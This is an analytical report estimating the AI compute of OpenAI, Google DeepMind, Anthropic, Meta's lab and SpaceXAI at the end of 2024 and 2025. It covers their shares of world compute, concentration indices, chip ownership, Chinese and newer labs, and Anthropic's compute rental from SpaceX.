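Meta owned about 1.84 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 460,000 of AMD chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 1.72 million H100e was running and that Meta's AI lab had 52 percent of it, or about 890,000. Meta used the rest to rank posts and ads.

Meta had also started renting compute. Its reported deals with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, another company that rents out AI chips, would cost $7 billion to $8 billion a year at full size, but they were just beginning. Epoch AI gives a 25 percent chance that none of this capacity was active in December, and otherwise assumes that Meta was paying $0.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year. The median estimate is $1.06 billion, enough to rent about 90,000 H100e at $1.34 an hour each. Adding all of this rented compute to the lab's share of Meta's own chips gives the estimate of 996,000.

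The lab's share is again the main source of uncertainty. Its 90% range is 33% to 81%, which gives a total of about 660,000 to 1.48 million H100e when everything else is held at the median.

Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. The lab could still have received more than half of the AI chips, because the core business also includes spending unrelated to AI. Suppose that 70 percent of Meta's capital spending was for AI and 51 percent of the total went to the core business. The 30 percent unrelated to AI is all core business, so 21 percent of the total goes to AI for ranking posts and ads. Generative AI gets the remaining 49 percent, which is 70 percent of the AI spending.

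The general formula is:

generative AI's share of AI spending = (100% − core business's share) ÷ AI's share of all spending

| AI's share of all spending | If 51% goes to the core business | If 70% goes to the core business |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49% | 30% |
| 70% | 70% | 43% |
| 60% | 82% | 50% |

Meta disclosed neither percentage, so its statement is consistent with almost any plausible split. Meta also made the statement before it began hiring heavily for the new lab and before it spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI. Its plans for its chips may also have changed since then.

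Outside estimates put the lab's share of Meta's compute closer to half. Industry commentators said on a podcast in mid-2025 that 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs went to recommender systems, the software that ranks posts and ads. SemiAnalysis estimates that roughly half of the compute Meta added in 2025 went to the lab. The podcast figures were offhand, and Epoch AI gives both sources limited weight, keeping a wide range for its own estimate.

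Meta's training clusters help set a minimum for how much compute its lab gets. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its frontier models, about 15 percent of the AI compute it owned. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later promised the lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher", but a lab with few researchers could have that without having the most compute.

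Epoch AI also doesn't know what Meta uses its AMD chips for. If the lab got none of them and 52 percent of the Nvidia chips, its total would be about 800,000 H100e.

Epoch AI estimates 248,000 H100e for the lab's predecessor at the end of 2024, with an interval of 124,000 to 480,000. It assumes a 45 percent share, slightly lower than in 2025, because Meta's push into frontier AI came later.

### SpaceXAI

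SpaceXAI had almost no competition for its chips in 2025. Most of them were in the Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centers, and Epoch AI assumes that the lab used both sites in full until Anthropic began renting capacity in May 2026. Estimating its compute therefore only requires counting the chips and working out when they started running:

- Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips by the end of 2025, or about 276,000 H100e. These counts come from company statements.
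- The first phase of Colossus 2 added 110,000 GB200s, or 278,000 H100e, by October 2025.
- The second phase added another 110,000 Blackwells by April 2026.

The first two items total 554,000 H100e. The main uncertainty is whether any of the second phase was running on 31 December. SpaceX reported 1.0 GW of capacity at the end of March 2026 but gave no figure for December. At the power per chip from the OpenAI estimate, Colossus 1 and the first phase of Colossus 2 would draw about 0.6 GW, or about 0.8 GW with the second phase. The reported 1.0 GW may include cooling. Most of the second phase was therefore probably in place by March, but it could have arrived at any time during the winter.

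Epoch AI's model of the site, which uses satellite images, indicates that Colossus 2 still had only its first 110,000 chips in January 2026. Because the model could be wrong, Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that some of the second phase was already running, so the interval extends much further above the median than below it.

SpaceX's filings also make it unlikely that the company owned much AI compute outside Colossus 1 and 2. In its May 2026 S-1, SpaceX put their combined capacity at about 1.0 GW, the same as the total it reported for the whole company in March.

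xAI also rented some chips. In 2024 it trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s from Oracle, which would have cost about $350 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. SpaceX's S-1 shows that its AI division's "infrastructure and cloud computing" expenses rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025, but much of that was probably for networking equipment and buildings. Epoch AI concludes that cloud spending was probably $1 billion to $2 billion in 2025 and almost certainly less than $3 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion to $2 billion would rent 57,000 to 114,000 H100e for a year. The model uses a range of 30,000 to 120,000, so even a large percentage error in this estimate would change the total only modestly.

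Epoch AI's methodology gives 635,000 H100e, while its announcement of 9 September 2026 gives 615,000, with an interval of 551,000 to 700,000. The 635,000 figure is better to use because the methodology presents it as the result of the current published model and shows each step. The lower figure equals 554,000 plus the median of 61,000 for other sites and clouds, so it may leave out the chance that the second phase had started. Epoch AI's changelog records no revision that would explain the difference, but the gap is only 3 percent, and both figures fall within the 600,000 to 700,000 that Epoch AI estimated in May.

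xAI had about 203,000 H100e at the end of 2024, with an uncertainty interval of 171,000 to 237,000. Only Colossus 1 was open then, and its second 100,000 chips were still coming online.

Since May 2026 SpaceXAI has had to share its parent's chips, as DeepMind does. Colossus 1 and 2 had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026. Renting out Colossus 1 left about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI, or less if Anthropic was already using part of Colossus 2. SpaceX was due to start renting out another 110,000 chips, probably about 280,000 H100e, to Google in October for $920 million a month. Reflection AI, a startup that develops open models, has a smaller deal.

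Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center in November 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to grow to about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027. SpaceX has bought Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and the two teams develop models together, so Epoch AI will probably count their compute together.

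## How compute is divided among the labs, and each one's share of the world total

The table puts Epoch AI's medians and 90% intervals for the five labs side by side:

| Lab | End of 2024 (H100e) | 90% interval | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 276,000–485,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 214,000–775,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8× |
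| Anthropic | 209,000 | 145,000–298,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 124,000–480,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 171,000–237,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 3.1× |
| Sum of medians | 1.46 million | | 6.15 million | | 4.2× |

### Which labs were ahead

OpenAI almost certainly had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. The intervals for the two estimates overlap, and if their errors were independent, there would be about a one in twelve chance that Anthropic had more. The actual chance is lower because both estimates convert electrical power into chips using the same figures for Nvidia's hardware, so some errors would move both in the same direction. OpenAI had also raised more money, and its cloud bill was more than twice as large as Anthropic's.

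OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is much less certain. Google had about 3.42 million H100e running, so DeepMind would have needed 51 percent of that to match the median estimate for OpenAI. Epoch AI's median estimate of DeepMind's share is 46 percent, with a range of 32 to 67 percent. If the errors in the two labs' estimates are independent, the probability that OpenAI was ahead is only about 60 percent.

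The accounting favors DeepMind because its total includes the chips behind Google Cloud's Gemini services, while OpenAI's total excludes Microsoft's chips. Adding Microsoft's chips could raise OpenAI's total to as much as 2.18 million H100e, 38 percent more than DeepMind's median. OpenAI is therefore slightly more likely to rank first.

Meta's lab probably had less compute than both OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta had about 1.72 million H100e running and rented perhaps 90,000 more. The lab would have needed nearly all of this to match OpenAI, leaving almost nothing for ranking posts and ads. But it could easily have had more than Anthropic. That would have taken about 64 percent of Meta's running chips, well within Epoch AI's range of 33 to 81 percent for the lab's share.

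SpaceXAI was probably fifth. Meta's lab would have ranked below it only if the lab had less than about 32 percent of Meta's chips, which is just outside that range.

The order at the end of 2024 is harder to establish. DeepMind has the highest median estimate, but its interval contains OpenAI's. Epoch AI's alternative estimate for OpenAI, based on OpenAI's cloud bill, is 506,000 H100e, which would put OpenAI first. The medians for Anthropic, Meta and xAI are within 45,000 H100e of one another, so their order is very uncertain.

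### Shares of the world total

Dividing the 2025 medians by the three world totals gives these shares:

| Lab | Of 20 million H100e sold | Of 16 million running (one-quarter lag) | Of 12 million running (two-quarter lag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8.7% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 7.9% | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Anthropic | 6.0% | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 5.0% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
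| SpaceXAI | 3.2% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| All five | 31% | 38% | 51% |

The middle column has the best single set of figures. The first column somewhat understates the labs' shares of usable compute because its total includes chips that weren't running yet.

Epoch AI's range of 10 to 15 percent for OpenAI mostly reflects whether the world total is taken as 16 million or 12 million H100e, with OpenAI's capacity held near 1.7 million. Uncertainty about OpenAI's capacity matters about as much. With the world total fixed at 16 million, the 90% interval for OpenAI's capacity gives a share of 7.8 to 13.7 percent.

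Epoch AI states that the five labs probably used less than half of the total. Simple division gives a share below half in the first two columns but not in the third. This isn't a fair test of the statement, though, because a longer lag would reduce the labs' compute as well as the world's.

With a two-quarter lag, OpenAI would have had fewer Blackwells, and its estimate would fall by about 17 percent to 1.45 million H100e, or 12 percent of the world total of 12 million. Google and Meta would also have had less hardware running, so the estimates would fall to about 1.26 million for DeepMind and about 0.84 million for Meta's lab. If the estimates for Anthropic and SpaceXAI stay the same, the five labs together would have 5.4 million H100e, or 45 percent of the world total instead of 51 percent.

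With a lag of half a quarter, the world had roughly 18 million H100e running and OpenAI had about 2.0 million, or 11 percent. OpenAI's share is 11 or 12 percent under any of these assumptions, so the lag affects it much less than the table suggests.

Adding the five medians slightly underestimates the likely total, which is about 6.25 million H100e, because the ranges for DeepMind and Meta extend further above their medians than below them. The five low ends add up to 4.3 million and the five high ends to 8.9 million, but the total would be that low or that high only if all five estimates were far off in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the total is about 5.2 to 7.5 million, or 33 to 47 percent of 16 million. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because an error in the lag would affect several labs at once.

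The share is therefore likely, but not certain, to be less than half. With a two-quarter lag, the top of the interval would be around 54 percent. Including the chips Microsoft uses for OpenAI's models would add at most about 3 percentage points if the world total is 16 million.

### Concentration among the five labs and in the world

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration by adding up the squares of the percentage shares. It reaches 10,000 when one company has everything. For the five labs' shares of their combined compute at the end of 2025, it is:

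28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.2² + 10.3² ≈ 2,200

An HHI of 2,200 means that the five labs are fairly evenly matched, about as concentrated as 4.5 equal companies would be. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, but any group of five has an HHI of at least 2,000, even if all five are the same size. Errors in the estimates would not change the result much. If DeepMind had 2.55 million H100e, the top of its interval, the HHI would rise only to about 2,400.

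Using the labs' shares of the 16 million H100e running worldwide gives a much lower number:

10.9² + 9.9² + 7.4² + 6.2² + 4.0² ≈ 330

The five labs have 38 percent of the world's computing power. Because the HHI is a sum of squared shares, measuring their shares against the world total multiplies their HHI by the square of that fraction, giving 0.384² × 2,200 ≈ 330.

The 330 points are only the labs' contribution to the world's HHI. Nobody has a full list of who uses the other 62 percent of compute. Meta's system for ranking posts and ads was probably one of the largest users, with about 5 percent of the world total. If none of these users had more than 6 percent, they would add at most 62 × 6, or about 370 points. The world's HHI would be no higher than about 700, far below the level that the merger guidelines treat as highly concentrated.

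OpenAI had 28 percent of the five labs' compute, and the five labs had 38 percent of the world's, so OpenAI had 0.28 × 0.38, or about 11 percent, of the world's. The field can be concentrated in a few large labs even if each uses a modest share of the world's chips, because most of the chips are used for other things.

A lab's share of the five labs' combined compute is more relevant to who can build the largest models, provided that the list isn't missing a large lab. Its share of the world total matters more for judging whether its purchases could leave other users short of chips.

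### Compared with 2024

Chip designers had sold about 6.7 million H100e by the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about 70 percent of Google's and Meta's chips were running at that point. If the same fraction held worldwide, about 4.7 million H100e were running.

| Share of the world's running AI compute | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 8.9% | 9.9% |
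| Anthropic | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 5.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| All five | 31% | 38% |
| Five labs' contribution to the world's HHI | 210 | 330 |

Compute remained about as evenly divided among the five labs as before, with an HHI of about 2,200. Their contribution to the world's HHI rose because their combined compute grew faster than the world's.

Some of these increases are weakly supported because the 2024 figures for DeepMind and Meta's lab are partly guesses and Anthropic's two figures come from different methods.

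Even the increase in OpenAI's share depends on the method. Estimated from its cloud bill, OpenAI's share of the running total was 10.8 percent for 2024 and 10.3 percent for 2025, so it didn't grow. The power estimates are more reliable, so its share probably did rise in 2025, but the size of the increase is quite uncertain.

### Is the largest lab's share tiny?

OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023. To calculate its share of the world total then, the table uses 1.9 million H100e, which is between two estimates. Epoch AI finds that the world added 2.7 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. The 2025 addition was about 13.3 million H100e, so the 2024 addition was about 4.9 million, which leaves about 1.8 million at the end of 2023. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022,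 which implies about 2.0 million.

| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute sold so far (H100e) | 1.9 million | 6.7 million | 20 million |
| OpenAI's compute (H100e) | 103,000 | 384,000 | 1.74 million |
| OpenAI's share of AI compute sold | 5% | 6% | 9% |
| OpenAI's share of all computing, at 8 bits | about 0.3% | about 1% | about 3% |

The last row assumes that phones, PCs and other ordinary devices had about 30 million H100e in all three years. They probably had somewhat less in 2023, but the share would still be well under 1 percent.

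The 2023 figure for AI chips is the least reliable. OpenAI rounded its power to 0.2 GW, so its compute could have been a quarter higher or lower, and its share anywhere from 4 to 7 percent. The world total for that year is also too low because Epoch AI's count leaves out some early chips, which overstates OpenAI's share. But many of the chips sold in 2023 were not yet running, and if only two-thirds were, OpenAI's share of running compute was about 8 percent.

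OpenAI's share of all the world's computing was tiny, especially in 2023. Even at the end of 2025, it was at most about 1 percent, measured at 32-bit precision. But OpenAI used about a ninth of the world's running AI compute at that time, roughly as much as all the AI compute in China.

The 2024 answer also depends on which lab was the largest. DeepMind's median estimate that year was 6 percent of the chips sold and 9 percent of those running, slightly above OpenAI's. The top of DeepMind's interval would be 12 and 16 percent, respectively.

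### One training run

A single training run uses a much smaller part of the world's compute than a lab does. The amount of work that the world's AI chips can do in a year is:

yearly work = chips × operations per second × seconds in a year × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach on average. With 16 million H100e and a utilization of 40 percent, this gives:

16 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 31.6 million × 0.40 ≈ 4 × 10²⁹ operations

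That is for 8-bit arithmetic. The total at 16 bits is half as much, or about 2 × 10²⁹.

The largest training run with a public estimate is the one for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Our World in Data. That is nearly twice the figure for Grok 4, the previous largest.

| Training run | Operations | Share of yearly work at 16 bits | Share at 8 bits |
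|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.47% | 0.24% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.25% | 0.13% |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 0.05% | 0.025% |

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* notes that the database makes no adjustment for precision. Without knowing how much of the run used each precision, we can only estimate Astra's figure as a quarter to half a percent.

The 40 percent utilization is reasonable for a large training run but may be too high for all the world's chips, many of which serve users and spend time waiting for data or requests. At an average of 20 percent, these chips would do half as much computation, and Astra's share would be nearly 1 percent at 16-bit precision.

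The share also depends on the date, because the 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, months before Astra's release. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year and chips took one quarter to install, about 21 million H100e were running on average over the twelve months to September 2026. Astra's run would be about 0.36 percent of the work those chips could do in that time at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization.

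The same method gives a larger share for Grok 4, because the world had far fewer chips when xAI trained it. The world averaged about 5.4 million H100e over the year to mid-2025, so Grok 4 used around 0.75 percent of that year's computing at 16-bit precision. The record compute for a single training run roughly doubled between the two models, while the world's computing capacity grew about fourfold.

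This doesn't prove that the largest runs are taking up less of the world's compute. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. Another lab may have done a larger run without anyone outside knowing.

Anthropic's recent models probably don't change the division of compute much. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an Anthropic statement that most of its frontier models were trained with no more than 10²⁶ operations, including training after the main run. A reply points out that the statement covers most but not all of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest could have used more.

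A training run uses a larger share of the world's chips while it is in progress than it does of the world's computing over a full year. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If these were GB200s, they would equal at least 253,000 H100e. That is about 1 percent of the roughly 26 million H100e running worldwide in mid-2026, and about 15 percent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, though a smaller share of what it had by the time of the run.

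At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 GB200s would need about 109 days to do 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations at 16 bits, or 54 days at 8 bits. Both are plausible lengths for a large run. This only weakly supports the estimate, because Epoch AI may have used the number of GPUs to calculate it.

The run was small even compared with OpenAI's own capacity. The 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do about 2.2 × 10²⁸ operations a year at 16 bits, so Astra's run would take about 4 percent of that. The estimate covers only the training of the finished model and excludes experiments and failed attempts, which use a lot of compute. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that labs want to be sure they have the right algorithm before committing to a long and expensive run.

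### Labs outside the five

All five labs are American, although Epoch AI considers the leading Chinese labs within the project's scope. No comparable estimates exist for individual Chinese labs, but the amount of AI compute in China limits how much any one of them could have.

As of November 2026, about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 was in China and 72 percent was in the United States, according to Epoch AI. If China's share was the same at the end of 2025, the country had about 1.6 million H100e running, slightly less than OpenAI. A Chinese lab would have needed about 40 percent of that compute to match SpaceXAI and nearly three-quarters of it to match Anthropic.

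This makes it unlikely that a Chinese lab was among the top four. It is harder to rule out a Chinese lab in fifth place, because estimates of China's total are uncertain and Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries. A large internet company could also give much of its compute to its lab.

Estimates based on revenue are much lower. The combined AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies is about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. If their compute were in the same proportion, the six would have had about 290,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or 1.8 percent of the world total. On average, each would have had about 50,000, or 0.3 percent. This is probably too low, because a company with other large businesses can pay for compute that its AI products don't yet earn back. The true total for the six is probably between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

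The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai are little help in estimating how much compute the largest Chinese labs have, because both companies are too small to be representative.

China's individual data centers are also small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 still had the 1.1 million H100e it had in mid-2026, Horinger has about 80,000, less than a third as many as Colossus 1.

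Evidence on newer American and European labs mostly consists of funding and supply deals:

- **Reflection AI** has the clearest figures. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that its two main contracts provide 0.08 to 0.12 GW, counting about 3.1 kilowatts for each GB300 chip and its share of the building. That would be 26,000 to 39,000 chips, or about 65,000 to 100,000 H100e. With more than 30 million H100e running worldwide by autumn 2026, Reflection's share was around 0.2 to 0.3 percent.
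- **Safe Superintelligence** has disclosed neither its chips nor its power. It had raised $3 billion by April 2025. If it spent all of that on compute over two years at $1.30 per H100e-hour, it could rent about 130,000 H100e, or 0.8 percent of the world's running total at the end of 2025. Its actual share was probably lower, since it also has to pay staff.
- **Thinking Machines Lab** has a partnership with Nvidia to deploy at least one gigawatt of chips. FutureSearch's median forecast is that 0.7 GW will be running for the lab by the end of 2028, a little over a third of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.
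- **Ineffable Intelligence**, based in London, has published no figures. FutureSearch's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 0.11 GW, but this relies on the lab's funding and partnerships rather than any record of its capacity.
- **AMI Labs**, Yann LeCun's company in Paris, and **Discovery Loop**, which Jeff Dean and three other well-known researchers launched in August 2026, have disclosed no capacity either. Google is reportedly supplying Discovery Loop's compute for at least its first year.

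None of these labs seems to have had even 1 percent of the world's AI compute. The forecasts for 2028 are less reliable than the figures for Reflection, because they depend on financing that the labs may not get.

If the list is missing a large lab, that lab most likely belongs to Microsoft or Amazon, since both develop their own models and have far more chips than any startup. If either company was giving its lab more than 635,000 H100e at the end of 2025, that lab would replace SpaceXAI in the top five and raise the top five's combined share above 38 percent, though probably by only a few percentage points.

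### How earlier estimates compare

In late 2024, public estimates mostly counted chips by owner, because Nvidia's sales to large customers were easier to trace than the use of chips inside data centers. Rough estimates from that time put Google's year-end total at 1.0 to 1.5 million H100e, Microsoft's at 750,000 to 900,000 and Meta's at about 600,000. Epoch AI's later estimate for Google is 1.36 million, near the upper end of the early range. Its estimate for Meta is 829,000. The difference from the early figure is mostly AMD chips, since Epoch AI also estimates that Meta had about 600,000 H100e of Nvidia chips.

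Those figures were much too high as estimates of what the companies' AI labs used. Epoch AI's median estimates for the same date are 420,000 H100e for DeepMind and 248,000 for Meta's lab, or about 30 percent of what each parent company owned.

Forecasts for individual labs were less accurate. Elon Musk had promised that xAI would have 300,000 Blackwell chips by the summer of 2025, and a reasonable guess in late 2024 was that it would have 200,000 to 400,000 by the end of 2025. It ended the year with about 140,000 in its two Colossus data centers, or more if some of the next phase was already running.

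Early estimates of the world total were closer. AI 2027 put the stock at 10 million H100e in March 2025. Epoch AI's later sales figures imply that chip designers had sold about 9 million by then, and that perhaps 7 million were running.

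## Who owns the chips, and what the rest of the world's compute does

The five labs used about 31 percent of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned about 71 percent of it, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

Google is the largest owner by a wide margin. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates its fleet at around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. TPUs make up about three-quarters of that fleet, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. Meta had about 12 percent of the world total, which leaves about 6.9 million H100e for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent.

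Ownership is also more concentrated than use as measured by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Even if Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had fleets of equal size, the five hyperscalers would contribute at least 1,150 points to the world's index for ownership. The index for use is probably no higher than about 700.

### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

Epoch AI assigns all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all Huawei chips to Chinese companies as a group. The owners of Nvidia's chips are harder to identify because many of the chips go to companies that assemble servers before reaching their final owners.

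Epoch AI splits Nvidia's sales in four steps:

1. Nvidia tells investors roughly how much of its data center revenue comes from its largest final customers. For most of 2025, "large cloud service providers" made up about 50 percent. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Adding Meta brings the total to about 60 percent.
2. Analysts' estimates divide that total among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's revenue to Microsoft, 9.3 percent to Meta, 7.5 percent to Amazon and 5.6 percent to Google. The research firm Omdia also put Microsoft far ahead, with 485,000 Hopper chips in 2024 against Meta's 224,000.
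3. Capital spending provides a check. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's budget in the middle of an AI boom. Epoch AI finds this implausible and raises Meta's share to about 13 percent.
4. Hyperscalers pay about 5 to 10 percent less per server than smaller cloud companies, so they get more chips per dollar than the average customer.

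The last correction is small. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of sales and get a discount d, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the average, is:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If h is 50 percent and d is between 5 and 10 percent, hyperscalers get 3 to 6 percent more chips than their share of revenue implies.

Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center sales over most of 2025, Meta for 13 percent, Amazon and Google for 9 percent each, and Oracle for 7 to 8 percent. Oracle's share is the least certain because few analysts cover the company. Epoch AI bases that estimate mostly on Oracle's capital spending, which was about half of Meta's but went almost entirely to equipment.

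A rough reconstruction puts the hyperscalers' share slightly below 71 percent. Sixty percent of Nvidia's 13 million H100e is 7.8 million. Google's TPUs add 3.7 million, Amazon's Trainium2 chips 0.9 million, and AMD chips perhaps 0.8 million if Omdia's 2024 split still holds. That makes 13.2 million, or 66 percent of 20 million. Epoch AI's own newsletter gave the share as "about two-thirds", up from about 60 percent. The share seems to be between two-thirds and 71 percent, and only a very large error would bring it below half.

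The increase in the hyperscalers' share since early 2024 is less certain than its current level. Epoch AI's count leaves out Google's chips from before 2023 and Amazon's from before 2024, which makes the hyperscalers' early share look too small. Their share of Nvidia's sales also fell in the quarter ending January 2026, when sales to other customers grew faster.

Epoch AI counts a company as the owner of the chips it seems to control, even if outside investors own part of the data center, as they do at Colossus 2. Hyperscalers also rent some chips. Microsoft, for example, rents from smaller cloud companies and then rents the capacity to its own customers.

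The 5 percent for Chinese companies, about 1 million H100e, covers only official purchases. Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved another 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e into China, which would bring the total to between 7 and 13 percent. This fits its separate estimate, from November 2026, that about 10 percent of the world's AI compute is in China. Trade data suggest that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia alone, according to Epoch AI. At $15,000 per H100e, that would be about 200,000 H100e. None of these figures include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

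### What a lab gets by renting

Renting lets a lab grow without paying for chips and buildings up front. Anthropic's suppliers, for example, borrow against its promise to pay. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but that by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

That promise is also the main risk for Anthropic. Kahn points out that much of its rent is fixed, while its own customers can leave at any time.

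A long contract gives a lab a secure supply but makes it harder to cut costs. The lab can leave a short contract more easily, but the supplier usually can too. OpenAI reportedly relies mostly on long contracts, while Anthropic has used both kinds.

Contracts also can't fully remove the conflict of interest when a lab rents compute from a rival. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models, and all three have invested in Anthropic and use Claude. In its S-1, Anthropic warned that these companies could put their own compute needs first and could learn about its business from its orders (Forlini). Their investments give them a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, so it's unclear how often they would act against it. Anthropic reduces the risk by spreading its work across several kinds of chips and suppliers, using software that took it years to build.

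### Anthropic in SpaceX's data centers

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is the best-documented case of a lab renting from a rival. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1. SpaceX's own lab apparently had trouble using the site. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers.

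Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares the terms that SpaceX published in June with those that Anthropic published in October:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total, if the contracts run to the end | about $44–46 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | 2029, month not given |
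| Earliest notice | After three months | January and March 2027, for two agreements |
| Notice period, for either side | 90 days | 90 days |

Most of the $120.5 billion is therefore optional. If both agreements ended in June 2027, Anthropic would owe about $22 billion from December 2026 on, less than a fifth of the full amount.

The compute seems expensive. The June terms covered about 325,000 GPUs. If the ones outside Colossus 1 were GB200s, the total was roughly 520,000 H100e, and Anthropic was paying about $3.30 per H100e-hour. A long-term H100 rental cost $1.30 an hour in August 2025, and Epoch AI reports that rental prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026, which would bring the rate to about $1.70. Anthropic was probably paying for speed, since few suppliers had hundreds of thousands of chips ready to use. The short notice period doesn't explain the price very well, because Musk said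 SpaceX had asked for it.

By the third quarter, SpaceX and Anthropic depended heavily on each other. SpaceX got 34.5 percent of its revenue, or about $5.03 billion, from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of short-term compute for the same quarter. SpaceX therefore probably supplied nearly all of Anthropic's short-term compute, and about half of its total compute by cost.

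Either SpaceX or Anthropic can use the exit clause. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if compute became scarcer, SpaceX could cancel and offer the same chips at two to three times the price, leaving Anthropic little choice but to pay. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap. *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports the exchange.

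The threat is real, but Anthropic's revenue limits how much SpaceX could charge it. Doubling the rent would bring it to $6.2 billion a month, while Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. Anthropic couldn't pay that much unless its revenue kept growing quickly. But SpaceX could also rent the chips to someone else. In a June letter to the US securities regulator, it wrote that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" and that it could instead use the chips for its own models.

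Even companies that own many chips sometimes rent more when they need them quickly. Google owns more AI compute than anyone else, but it pays SpaceX $920 million a month for the use of 110,000 chips, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour if they are GB200s. Google can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

A lab that rents computing power is also exposed to some of its supplier's other problems. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) recounts Musk's public criticism of Claude, so SpaceX's relationship with Anthropic could worsen for reasons unrelated to price. In July 2026 a lawsuit sought to shut down the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, alleging that SpaceX lacked the required permits. A shutdown could have cut off part of Anthropic's capacity, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险*.

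### Anthropic Direct and OpenAI's sites

Anthropic Direct is meant to make Anthropic less dependent on the big cloud companies. Outside partners find the land and power and run the data centers, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment for five years. Anthropic expects this arrangement to be cheaper in the long run and to supply a growing share of its compute.

Anthropic will have more control over these data centers, but it will still be a tenant. Its rivals Google and Amazon also remain involved. Forlini lists up to $42 billion of potential financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, so those two would provide almost half of the total.

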